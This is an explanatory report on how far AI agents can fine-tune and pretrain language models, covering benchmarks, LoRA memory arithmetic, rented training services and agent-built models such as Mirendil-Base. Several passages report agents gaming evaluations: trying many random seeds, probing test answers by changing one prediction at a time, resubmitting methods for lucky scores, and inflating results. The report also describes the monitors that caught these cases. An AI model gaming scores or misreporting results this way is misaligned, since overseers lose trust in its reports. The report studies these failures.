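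Ma and colleagues tested the system on ten fine-tuning tasks, and on several it beat human experts' recipes. They kept the models small so that experiments would finish quickly. In the molecule-generation task, the agent fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. By the formula, training it on 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so one H100 could do it in under an hour. The cluster mainly lets the agent try several variants at once.

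### Training an agent to train models

Dan Austin, a software engineer who publishes as Danau5tin, used reinforcement learning to make an agent better at training Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 1.7 billion parameters. Austin released the agent in July 2026 as *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*. It is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. For each task, the agent chooses which size of model to train and writes a complete reinforcement-learning job, including the data, reward rules and settings. The job runs once, and a hidden test scores the small model. That score is part of the agent's own reward, which Austin's program uses to update the agent through LoRA.

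The project ran about 1,750 of these jobs. If each took half an hour on an H100, which is a guess, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP. The agent chose the larger model in 42% of jobs at the start and 95% by the end. On a type of task that Austin had kept out of training, its average reward rose from 0.399 to 0.545, then fell to 0.49. Each average covers only ten attempts, so the improvement may be partly noise.

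*AI Trains AI* (2026), a commentary on the project, explains that the agent first learned to write jobs that would run, and the small models began to improve only in the second half of training. It also describes an earlier attempt in which a bug kept the scoring program from ever detecting tool use, which was worth 40% of the small models' score. The agent's reward went up anyway. Austin discarded those weights, redesigned the tests and started again. People also chose the tasks, the reward and the two base models, so the agent learned to do well within a fairly narrow set of options.

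Imitation has produced a clearer gain. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built 281 post-training tasks and recorded frontier models working on them. They discarded runs that involved cheating or failed to improve the model, then fine-tuned the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on the remaining 324 sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08 to 29.95, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.80 in their tests. They had downloaded useful datasets in advance, which made the task somewhat easier. Still, a model anyone can download appears able to learn to post-train small models about as well as a frontier model from earlier in the year.

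### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested whether agents can do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, by training small open-weight models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model of 0.5 billion parameters labels training data, often wrongly, and the agents have to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on those labels so that it performs as if the labels had all been correct. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

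(student trained with the new method − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, according to Anthropic. Each training job took less than two hours. If every agent had kept one H100 busy throughout, together they would have used about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute available to each agent in InnovationEval.

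The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It corrects bad labels using the model's preferences between pairs of answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit these preferences well enough, so this test does not show that the method fails on all large models.

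These agents cheated too. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

In August 2026, Anthropic tested agents on safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The models they fine-tuned had 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, and each job had about 30 minutes on an H200. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and typically tried 150 to 200 methods.

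The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem, and also helped on a test that the agents had never seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers had no chance to revise them after seeing results.

| Campaign | Model size | One job (FLOP) | Whole campaign (FLOP) |
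|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench, one assignment | 1.7–4 billion | about 10¹⁸ | up to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner, one problem | 2–7 billion | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1–2 × 10²⁰ |
| Wen and colleagues, nine agents | 4 billion | up to 3 × 10¹⁸ | about 10²¹ |

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also gave agents much larger models to fine-tune. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They reduced all ten problems together. The Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, is the largest open-weight model in any of these tests.

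In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data, because the researchers had fixed the training method to keep experiments cheap.

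Opus 4.8 is probably the largest model that an agent has fine-tuned in a published test, but the training job was tiny. The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but if it has 100 billion active parameters and each example is 1,000 tokens long, one pass through the data would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 can do that much computation in about an hour, although training would require enough chips to hold the whole model in memory.

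Cheating was rarer in the August study, where monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The lower rate may partly reflect a stricter set-up than PostTrainBench's. A monitor had to approve each method's code before the agent could run it, and the agents never saw the test questions.

### What the scores leave out

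In PostTrainBench, an agent submits 28 separate models, and each takes only the test it was trained for. The makers' 51.1% comes from four general-purpose models that each took all seven tests. An agent's model trained for ten hours on function calling may have become worse at writing or arithmetic without losing a point. Beating Google on one test is therefore a much smaller achievement than producing a chat assistant as good as Google's. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did check for this kind of damage, and rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

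PostTrainBench doesn't test safety either. None of its seven benchmarks requires a model to refuse a harmful request, and the health benchmark rewards complete advice. The base models have had no safety training, and an agent that added some would have less time to raise its score. The finished models may pick up some caution by accident, but the score would not measure it. This can happen because public training data often includes answers from chat assistants that refuse harmful requests.

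Anthropic's August study suggests that agents can do safety training when people ask for it and measure the result. Gao and colleagues included about 40 safety tasks among their 281, so their agent has also had some practice. It is uncertain whether the training would last. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did not test whether their gains survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which an agent would do next if its goal were a better programmer. Their methods also need a benchmark or an automated audit for each problem, so they can't fix a failure that nobody can measure yet.

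## Can an agent fine-tune the largest open-weight models?

Agents can fine-tune open-weight models of up to about a trillion parameters, and at least one agent has done it. The agent needs either a server with eight large GPUs or an account with a company that rents out training. Memory is the main obstacle at this size. One H100 could do the arithmetic for a modest fine-tuning job in about ten hours, but the weights alone, even in a compact format, would fill the memory of more than six H100s.

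### Memory runs out first

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. In the usual set-up, the chips hold five numbers for every parameter:

- the weight that the model calculates with (2 bytes)
- the gradient, which is the correction that the latest batch of text calls for (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the weight, so that small corrections don't vanish in rounding (4 bytes)
- two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which Adam, the standard optimizer, uses to set the size of each step (4 bytes each)

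That comes to 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 4 billion parameters takes 64 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, and the intermediate results of the forward pass soon fill the remaining 16 GB. This is probably why PostTrainBench, which gives each agent one H100, uses models of no more than 4 billion parameters.

A trillion parameters take 16 TB, which would fill 200 H100s and leave no room for intermediate results. The Muon optimizer reduces the total to 12 bytes per parameter by keeping one running average instead of two. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained with a variant of Muon. But 12 TB is still far more than any single server holds.

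The leading open-weight models are mostly mixtures of experts, which makes the mismatch between compute and memory worse. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters to process each token. But different tokens use different experts, so a large batch updates nearly every parameter, and each one needs 16 bytes of memory.

Moonshot's newer models are almost three times as large. Moonshot AI's page for the weights, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot released the weights of an update, K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that it is the same size and ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which scores agents on real users' sessions.

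The American startup Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November with 594 billion, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion, according to *Inkling*, a page by the model-hosting company Doubleword.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Memory for full fine-tuning | H100s to hold that |
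|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB | 45 TB | 560 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.5 TB | 16 TB | 200 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 0.49 TB | 15.6 TB | 195 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 0.3 TB | 9.5 TB | 119 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 0.28 TB | 8.8 TB | 110 |

An agent with a few thousand GPU-hours, like those in InnovationEval, would have enough total compute to fine-tune any of these models, but it would have trouble getting 200 chips at once.

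### How LoRA gets around the limit

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in every matrix. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. Whoever runs the job chooses *r*, which is called the rank. Training freezes the original weights and adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together are called an adapter. *B* usually starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before.

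The method relies on fine-tuning making simple changes to a matrix. Shanvit Shetty explains on a personal site that these changes can be captured with far fewer numbers than the full matrix contains. Kimi K3's layers pass along lists of 7,168 numbers, and a square matrix of that width has about 51 million entries. At rank 32, *A* and *B* together have about 459,000, just under 1% as many.

Only those new entries need gradients, precise copies and running averages. The chips still have to read the frozen weights, but they can keep them in a compressed format because training doesn't need to make small changes to them. Four bits per weight, or half a byte, is usually enough. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights throughout post-training, so storing its weights this way should reduce quality little or not at all.

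For a model with a trillion parameters, the frozen weights then take 500 GB. If the adapters add 1%, they have 10 billion parameters and take another 160 GB at 16 bytes each. The total is 660 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB on a server with eight H100s, so the model would fit there only with smaller adapters. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 GB, which would leave more than 450 GB for intermediate results, so LoRA reduces the requirement from 25 servers to one.

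Dell's hardware catalogue is consistent with this arithmetic. It lists Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, another trillion-parameter model, as compatible with a server of H200s. For Kimi K3, it lists only a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. That server has more than 2 TB of memory, enough for K3's 1.4 TB of weights. These listings are for running the models, but the frozen weights take up the same space during LoRA training.

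### A worked example

Suppose an agent wants to train an adapter for a model like Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens, which is about 200,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The usual formula gives

6 × 32 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

LoRA needs about a third less compute than full fine-tuning. Two of the six operations calculate how each weight should change, and the program can skip them for the frozen weights, which make up almost the whole model. The remaining four bring the job to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilization does 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in ten hours, so the compute that PostTrainBench allows for a 4-billion-parameter model would be about enough to fine-tune a trillion-parameter one.

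Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula. The agent's fine-tuning job would add less than 0.001% to that.

In practice, the job would take more than ten chip-hours. Workshop Labs wrote its own code to train Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, on one server with eight H200s. The first version processed 125 tokens a second, according to addiefoote8 on Hacker News. At that rate, 100 million tokens would take more than nine days. The team then divided the experts among the chips and made many other improvements. The final version processes 6,660 tokens a second and would finish the same job in just over four hours.

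About four hours on eight chips is 33 GPU-hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. The training almost certainly used LoRA, since a full fine-tune would not fit on that server, and in that case the chips ran at only about 11% of their peak speed. More importantly, the first version of the code would need about 1,800 GPU-hours for the job that the last version does in 33. At this scale, an agent that runs its own server can waste far more compute on inefficient software than it could save by choosing a slightly smaller model.

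### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In supervised fine-tuning, the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write it, usually by attempting each task several times.

Generating text takes two operations per active parameter per token, which raises the arithmetic of a LoRA job from four operations to six. The job needs more compute mainly because the model writes so much text. Suppose a job has 100 training steps, and in each step the model makes 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. That is about 100,000 attempts and a billion tokens. For Kimi K2, this takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at least ten times as much as the worked example.

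Generation also uses chips inefficiently. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch weights from memory for each one, so they spend much of their time waiting. Writing many answers in parallel helps, but some finish long before others, especially if the model is using tools. *Prime Intellect*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, lists uneven GPU use and long-running tasks among the costs of this kind of training. It also points out that a job with poor results may need further experiments, and an agent that has designed a bad reward may only find out after paying for the whole run.

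Developers use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Thinking Machines Lab post-trained Inkling on more than 30 million attempts, about 300 times as many as in the example above. If those attempts also averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the compute was about 10²³ FLOP, or more than 20 times an InnovationEval agent's total budget. An agent has enough compute to teach a very large model a narrow skill by reinforcement learning, but far from enough to repeat the post-training that made the model generally useful.

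### What LoRA does less well

The product *BA* can change a matrix in only *r* independent directions. This is usually enough to learn a writing style, an output format or a narrow skill. It becomes a constraint when the training data contains a lot that the model doesn't know, such as a new language or a large body of technical literature. Full fine-tuning generally does better in those cases because it has much more room to store what it learns. Reinforcement learning probably suits LoRA better than the compute it needs would suggest, because a score for an attempt carries very little information compared with a page of new text.

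The constraint also has an advantage. Shetty notes that full fine-tuning can make a model lose what it had learned before, while LoRA tends to preserve it. This helps an agent that lacks the resources to check everything a trillion-parameter model could do before fine-tuning.

An agent also can't redesign a model with adapters. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 by reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, but it also replaced some of the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, with a design that needs less compute for long texts. New layers have no useful weights to freeze, so the developer has to train them in full. An agent limited to LoRA can therefore adapt K3 to its purposes but could not have made K3.1 Pro from it.

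### Renting the training

An agent can fine-tune open-weight models without its own server because several companies host them on their GPUs and let customers train them over the internet. LoRA makes this cheaper because many customers can share the same hardware while each trains a separate adapter.

The best-known service is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), anyone who wanted to post-train a model before Tinker launched in October 2025 had to hire an infrastructure team, find GPUs, set up the software and deal with failed runs. With Tinker, the customer supplies the data and writes the training loop, including the rule that scores the model's output. The Decoder reports that Tinker allocates the chips, handles hardware failures and schedules the jobs.

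Tinker removes most of the difficulties that come with a model's size. The customer switches models by changing one string in the code, so an agent that can fine-tune a small model can also start a job on a very large one. The agent does not need to know how to spread experts across eight chips, or how to make the other improvements that Workshop Labs had to work out for itself. It still has to choose good data, set the learning rate and judge whether the result is any better, and agents often got these wrong on small models.

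For a year, customers of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker have been able to fine-tune models of about a trillion parameters. The company announced support for Kimi K2 Thinking, then Tinker's largest model, in December 2025 and added Inkling in July 2026.

The service charges by the token. LLM Reference's *Tinker*, a price listing from November 2026, covers three models. The cheapest costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million generated, and the most expensive costs $1.87 and $4.68. modelcompare.dev's *thinkingmachines* (2026) lists those higher prices for Inkling and twice as much for its long-context version. Training is priced separately, but a training step takes two to three times the arithmetic of reading the same text, so training Inkling on 100 million tokens would probably cost $400 to $600. Generating the billion tokens in the reinforcement-learning example would cost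 about $4,700, not including training.

Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, has built a way for coding agents to train models on its GPUs. *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) introduces a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts for doing this that works with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A person asks for a model in plain English, and the agent checks the data format, picks a GPU, writes the training script and estimates the cost. Once the person approves, the agent submits and monitors the job.

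In Hugging Face's example, an agent fine-tunes a model of 0.6 billion parameters in 20 minutes for about 30 cents. A full run on a model of 3 billion to 7 billion parameters costs $15 to $40. Hugging Face's skill switches to LoRA above 3 billion parameters, close to where the 16-byte rule would put the limit for a single chip. Hugging Face advertises a range of up to 70 billion parameters, but the same article describes the jobs as unsuitable for models above 7 billion, so 7 billion is the safer figure. A reader pointed out the contradiction in the comments. The service matters more for its number of users than for the size of its models. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* page lists 34,575 installations of the plugin that includes it, although not everyone who installs the plugin trains a model.

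Prime Intellect, the company behind the agents' speedrun experiments, specializes in reinforcement learning. Its hosted training service became generally available in May 2026, offering 14 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and charging by the token. The customer defines the tasks and the scoring. The service generates and scores attempts, trains a LoRA adapter, and keeps updating the copy of the model that generates the next attempts. According to Sacra, customers had run more than 10,000 training jobs by the launch.

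By October 2026 the company's shared LoRA service had stopped accepting new jobs, and the company was testing full-parameter training, which it bills by the GPU-hour. A customer who can pay for enough GPUs can now avoid LoRA's limits without having to manage the cluster. But the customer also pays for time the GPUs sit idle, so an agent that uses them inefficiently would waste more money than it would on a service that charges by the token.

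### The largest fine-tune an agent has launched

Inkling appears to be the largest model of known size that an agent has fine-tuned, and the agent was Inkling itself. Thinking Machines Lab published a demonstration of this when it released the model. traeai's *Inkling* (2026), a copy of the announcement, has a fuller transcript, in which a person asks Inkling to fine-tune itself to never use the letter *e* and then switch to the new version.

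Inkling wrote a scoring rule that gave an answer ten points if it contained no *e* and zero otherwise. It generated its own examples and used Tinker to train on them for 96 steps. It then compared the result with the original and prepared the new weights, and a supervising program restarted Inkling with them. The process took about 27 minutes. The new version was later asked what to do when a team releases a language model, and it gave a sensible, grammatical answer that contained no *e*.

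The demonstration shows that an agent can run the whole loop on a model of 975 billion parameters, but it is little evidence of how well agents do research at that size. The task was a novelty that the company chose for a product launch. Inkling wrote only about 70 lines of code for it, and the routine for switching to the new weights seems to have been ready in advance. The test was also weak, because an empty answer would get full marks under the rule Inkling wrote.

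The job probably also used very little compute. If each step processed 128 examples of 500 tokens, which is a guess, the training took about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about as much as one of Prime Intellect's speedrun jobs, which trained models with roughly 1/8,000 as many parameters.

Anthropic's experiment with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, whose size is unpublished, may have involved an even larger model. The research was also far more demanding, although the agent could choose only the data. The largest open-weight model that agents have worked on for days at a time is still Qwen2.5-72B, in the same study.

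In a more serious demonstration, Inkling 2 Small, itself a large model, fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters) in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. According to 智东西, it wrote its own evaluation, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the fine-tuned model's prediction error on unseen data was about 15% lower than the original's. The price is more than ten times what Hugging Face quotes for a model of that size, presumably because it covers several training jobs and perhaps the agent's own tokens.

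People have already gone further than agents with the largest models. In *PunTune 0.6*, aimatey used reinforcement learning on Tinker to train a rank-32 adapter that makes Inkling answer any request with a dad joke. This took seven versions of the reward. An agent with the same account could have submitted the same jobs, and research agents routinely redesign rewards after seeing what went wrong. The project is evidence of what Tinker allows, but it shouldn't count as a fine-tune by an agent.

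An agent might be able to fine-tune Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but nobody appears to have published a case of an agent fine-tuning a model of that size. K3's weights fit on one server of B300s, with several hundred gigabytes left for adapters and intermediate results. This memory calculation is currently the only basis for thinking that agents could go from 975 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. The agent would also need training code that handles K3's unusual design. K3 could itself be the agent, since Moonshot measured it at 36.6% on PostTrainBench, compared with 41.4% for Fable 5.

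## What part do agents play in the largest training runs?

In the largest training runs that developers have described, agents write most of the code, run experiments and watch for faults, while people decide what to train and how much to spend. The clearest case is Mirendil-Base, a model of 100 billion to 500 billion parameters that one researcher pretrained with the help of agents. Even at 100 billion parameters, it would be about 350 times the size of the largest model an agent has clearly pretrained alone. OpenAI has published detailed figures on how its researchers use agents, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how much training compute its agents commit.

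### Mirendil-Base

Mirendil is a San Francisco startup that develops AI for doing AI research, founded by Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta after they left Anthropic in December 2025. In October 2026 it described its first model in a post titled *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team*. According to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese article on the project, a model of this size normally takes at least dozens of people, and large companies assign hundreds. Some study the model's design, some clean and mix trillions of tokens of text, and some watch thousands of chips to keep the training from stopping. At Mirendil, one researcher working with agents did all of this in three and a half months for less than $10 million.

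The project began with an empty code repository. The researcher and the agents could use general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch and JAX and consult popular open-source projects as examples, but they could not adopt an existing pretraining framework. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, including the training infrastructure, the model's architecture and the data pipeline. They also ran the experiments and tracked down errors.

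All the training data was public, mostly code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. Mirendil bought no data, generated none, and did not train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). This matters for judging the result because distillation would have been an easy way to benefit from another developer's work.

The researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). 字母榜 adds that the researcher set the overall direction and could stop the agents at critical points. So a person directed the work on Mirendil-Base, and agents did most of it. The company agrees that it has not reached fully autonomous self-improvement.

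The 99% figure measures only who wrote the code. It would be the same if a researcher had rejected nine versions and kept the tenth. Deciding which results to trust may also have been most of the difficulty. In InnovationEval, both agents inflated their results, and in Prime Intellect's contest, the agents dropped good ideas because they had tuned them badly. An agent left alone with a budget of millions could have made the same mistakes at much greater cost.

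The phrase "one researcher" also leaves out some help. Mirendil has about 20 employees, most of them from leading AI companies, and Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research. The researcher presumably used agents and tools that colleagues had prepared. 字母榜 doubts that an ordinary engineer could repeat the project, and this seems right, since the only job left for a human was the one that takes the most experience.

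### How good the model is

*硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that Mirendil tested Mirendil-Base on seven outside code repositories that were not used in training. The test measured cross-entropy, a form of prediction error, so lower is better. Kimi K3 averaged 0.193 and Mirendil-Base 0.222. GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nemotron-550B-Base followed in that order, but the article gives no figures for them.

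If the scores are per byte, Mirendil-Base would need about 15% more space than Kimi K3 to encode the same code. If they are per token, the comparison is less reliable.

The gap to Kimi K3 is probably larger than it looks, because Kimi K3 beat a base model despite having been through post-training. 字母榜 points out that post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at this kind of prediction. It may also have lowered the result for GLM-5.3, which is listed without "Base" in its name. The comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is fairer, since both are base models.

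Mirendil-Base also specializes in code, while its competitors were trained on many subjects. A narrow model can beat a broader one on its own subject with less compute. Mirendil had only begun post-training when it announced the model, so the test measured how well the model predicted code but not whether it could fix a bug on request.

### What $10 million can buy

Mirendil's budget puts a rough ceiling on the size of the training job. Renting an H100 costs about $2.50 an hour, so $10 million pays for 4 million hours. At 40% utilization, that gives

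4 × 10⁶ hours × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The actual job must have been smaller because, according to 字母榜, the budget also had to cover the agents' tokens, data processing and all the research experiments. 杨 describes the $10 million as the cost of compute but gives no breakdown.

The agents' tokens could have been a large expense. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users of coding agents at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day. Three and a half months at that rate would cost about $2.4 million. The table shows what would be left for the final run if Mirendil's researcher spent that much, though this spending figure is only a guess.

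| How the $10 million divides | H100-hours for the final run | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to the final run | 4 million | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| $2.4 million for agents' tokens, the rest for the final run | 3 million | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| $2.4 million for tokens, the rest split evenly between experiments and the final run | 1.5 million | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Another company's prices lead to a similar estimate. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI developer Magic, describes a training run that used about half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and cost about $0.5 million on newer Nvidia chips. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Magic then scaled up its own run tenfold, to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $4 million. At that price, $10 million buys about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

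The ceiling could be higher, because an H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed assumed here and a large customer may pay less than $2.50 an hour. Either would probably raise it by no more than a factor of two or so.

A budget of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model in Mirendil's range. It could train a 100-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token on 10 trillion tokens, or a mixture-of-experts model of the same size on several times more. Using 4 million chip-hours evenly over three and a half months would take about 1,600 chips. The final run probably used more chips for a shorter time, since the agents had to write the training code first.

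| Training run or campaign | FLOP | Compared with Mirendil's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval, one agent's whole budget | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 1,400 times smaller |
| Prime Intellect, two agents for two weeks | 2 × 10²² | 300 times smaller |
| Kimi K2, pretraining | 3 × 10²⁴ | half the size |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | more than 80 times larger |

Mirendil-Base is far beyond anything that agents have trained alone, but well short of the largest known run. Its cost was not especially low either. At $2.50 an hour, Kimi K2's pretraining would have cost about $5 million. Magic's $0.5 million run matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, which scored below Mirendil-Base on the code test, and Magic credits more efficient training methods. Mirendil also reports large efficiency gains, from a better architecture, a better mix of data and faster kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on each chip), but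 its project stands out for how few people it needed.

### The larger models

Mirendil was already training two larger models when it announced Mirendil-Base. In late October, Mirendil-Base-Large, which has between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, was 80% trained, and Mirendil-Base-XL, which has between 2 trillion and 10 trillion, was 19% trained. According to 字母榜, the XL model's score had almost caught up with the Large model's. 杨 reports that both were improving about as fast as the company expected for their size.

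Those interim scores are a weak guide to the finished models. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the prediction error then falls faster for a while. The Large model was much closer to that stage than the XL model.

Mirendil has not published the compute for either run, but its funding gives a rough limit. The company announced a $200 million seed round in June and another $1 billion on 12 November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the whole seed round would have bought about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a quarter of Grok 4's compute. Nvidia also invested an undisclosed amount, so the limit may be somewhat higher. The $1 billion would pay for more than Grok 4's compute if Mirendil spent most of it on one run.

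字母榜 concludes that one person could soon train a trillion-parameter model. That may be true, but the figures of one researcher, three and a half months and $10 million are for Mirendil-Base. A larger run needs more chips working together, and more of them will fail. Bad decisions also cost more in a larger run, so a company might well want more than one person to check each decision.

### Flint

Recursive, whose autoresearch system set records on nanochat and the nanoGPT speedrun, has also used agents to build a model for release. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes a coding model with 40 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active. A "small team of people and agents" built it from scratch in under four months. The company's research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part of the process, including the data, training recipes, infrastructure and the software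 that runs the finished model.

Flint is smaller than Mirendil-Base but further along in development. It outscores other mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on three coding-agent tests, which involve reading files, making changes and running commands. Flint is therefore a better example than Mirendil-Base of a model that agents helped to build and that can itself work as an agent.

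Training Flint takes surprisingly little compute for its size. By the formula, each trillion tokens costs

6 × 2.5 billion × 1 trillion = 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than Prime Intellect's agents used in two weeks on 124-million-parameter models. Even on 10 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the run would take about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $260,000 on rented H100s, not counting the experiments that produced the recipe.

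The models differ more in the memory they need. The table applies the rule of 16 bytes per parameter for full training.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for training | H100s to hold that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 40 billion | 0.64 TB | 8 |
| Mirendil-Base | 100–500 billion | 1.6–8 TB | 20–100 |
| Mirendil-Base-Large | 500 billion–2 trillion | 8–32 TB | 100–400 |
| Mirendil-Base-XL | 2–10 trillion | 32–160 TB | 400–2,000 |

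The division of labor between people and agents is less clear for Flint than at Mirendil. Agents that helped develop nearly every part of Flint could have designed those parts or tested settings that people had chosen. Recursive credits a team of people and agents, so Flint counts as a project that people directed.

### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI has described the work of its agents in more detail than other large developers have. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means an AI that completes clearly specified research tasks for the people directing it, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The company aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

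By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for every human workday. That is equivalent to each researcher keeping one agent running day and night. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. These figures don't measure useful output, and an hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

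OpenAI also reports that, at the prices it charges customers, the median researcher uses more than $600 of agent computation a day, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. At $2.50 an hour, $7,000 would rent an H100 for 2,800 hours, nearly the entire chip budget of an InnovationEval agent. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but for the heaviest users, running the agents has become a serious expense even before they train anything.

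OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by research activity, using six categories from Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Agents have also taken over much of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw fewer visitors in 2026, and one team ended its office hours.

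Agents come closest to the largest runs by monitoring them. A run on thousands of chips needs constant attention, because a failed chip or a sudden jump in prediction error can waste a lot of compute before anyone notices. People find this work tedious, especially at night. An agent can read the logs continuously and call a person when something looks wrong.

Checking on training runs is also one of the things agents do best. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. A 79% success rate is useful if a person or another agent looks again at anything doubtful, but it is too low to let one agent decide alone whether to stop a run that costs millions.

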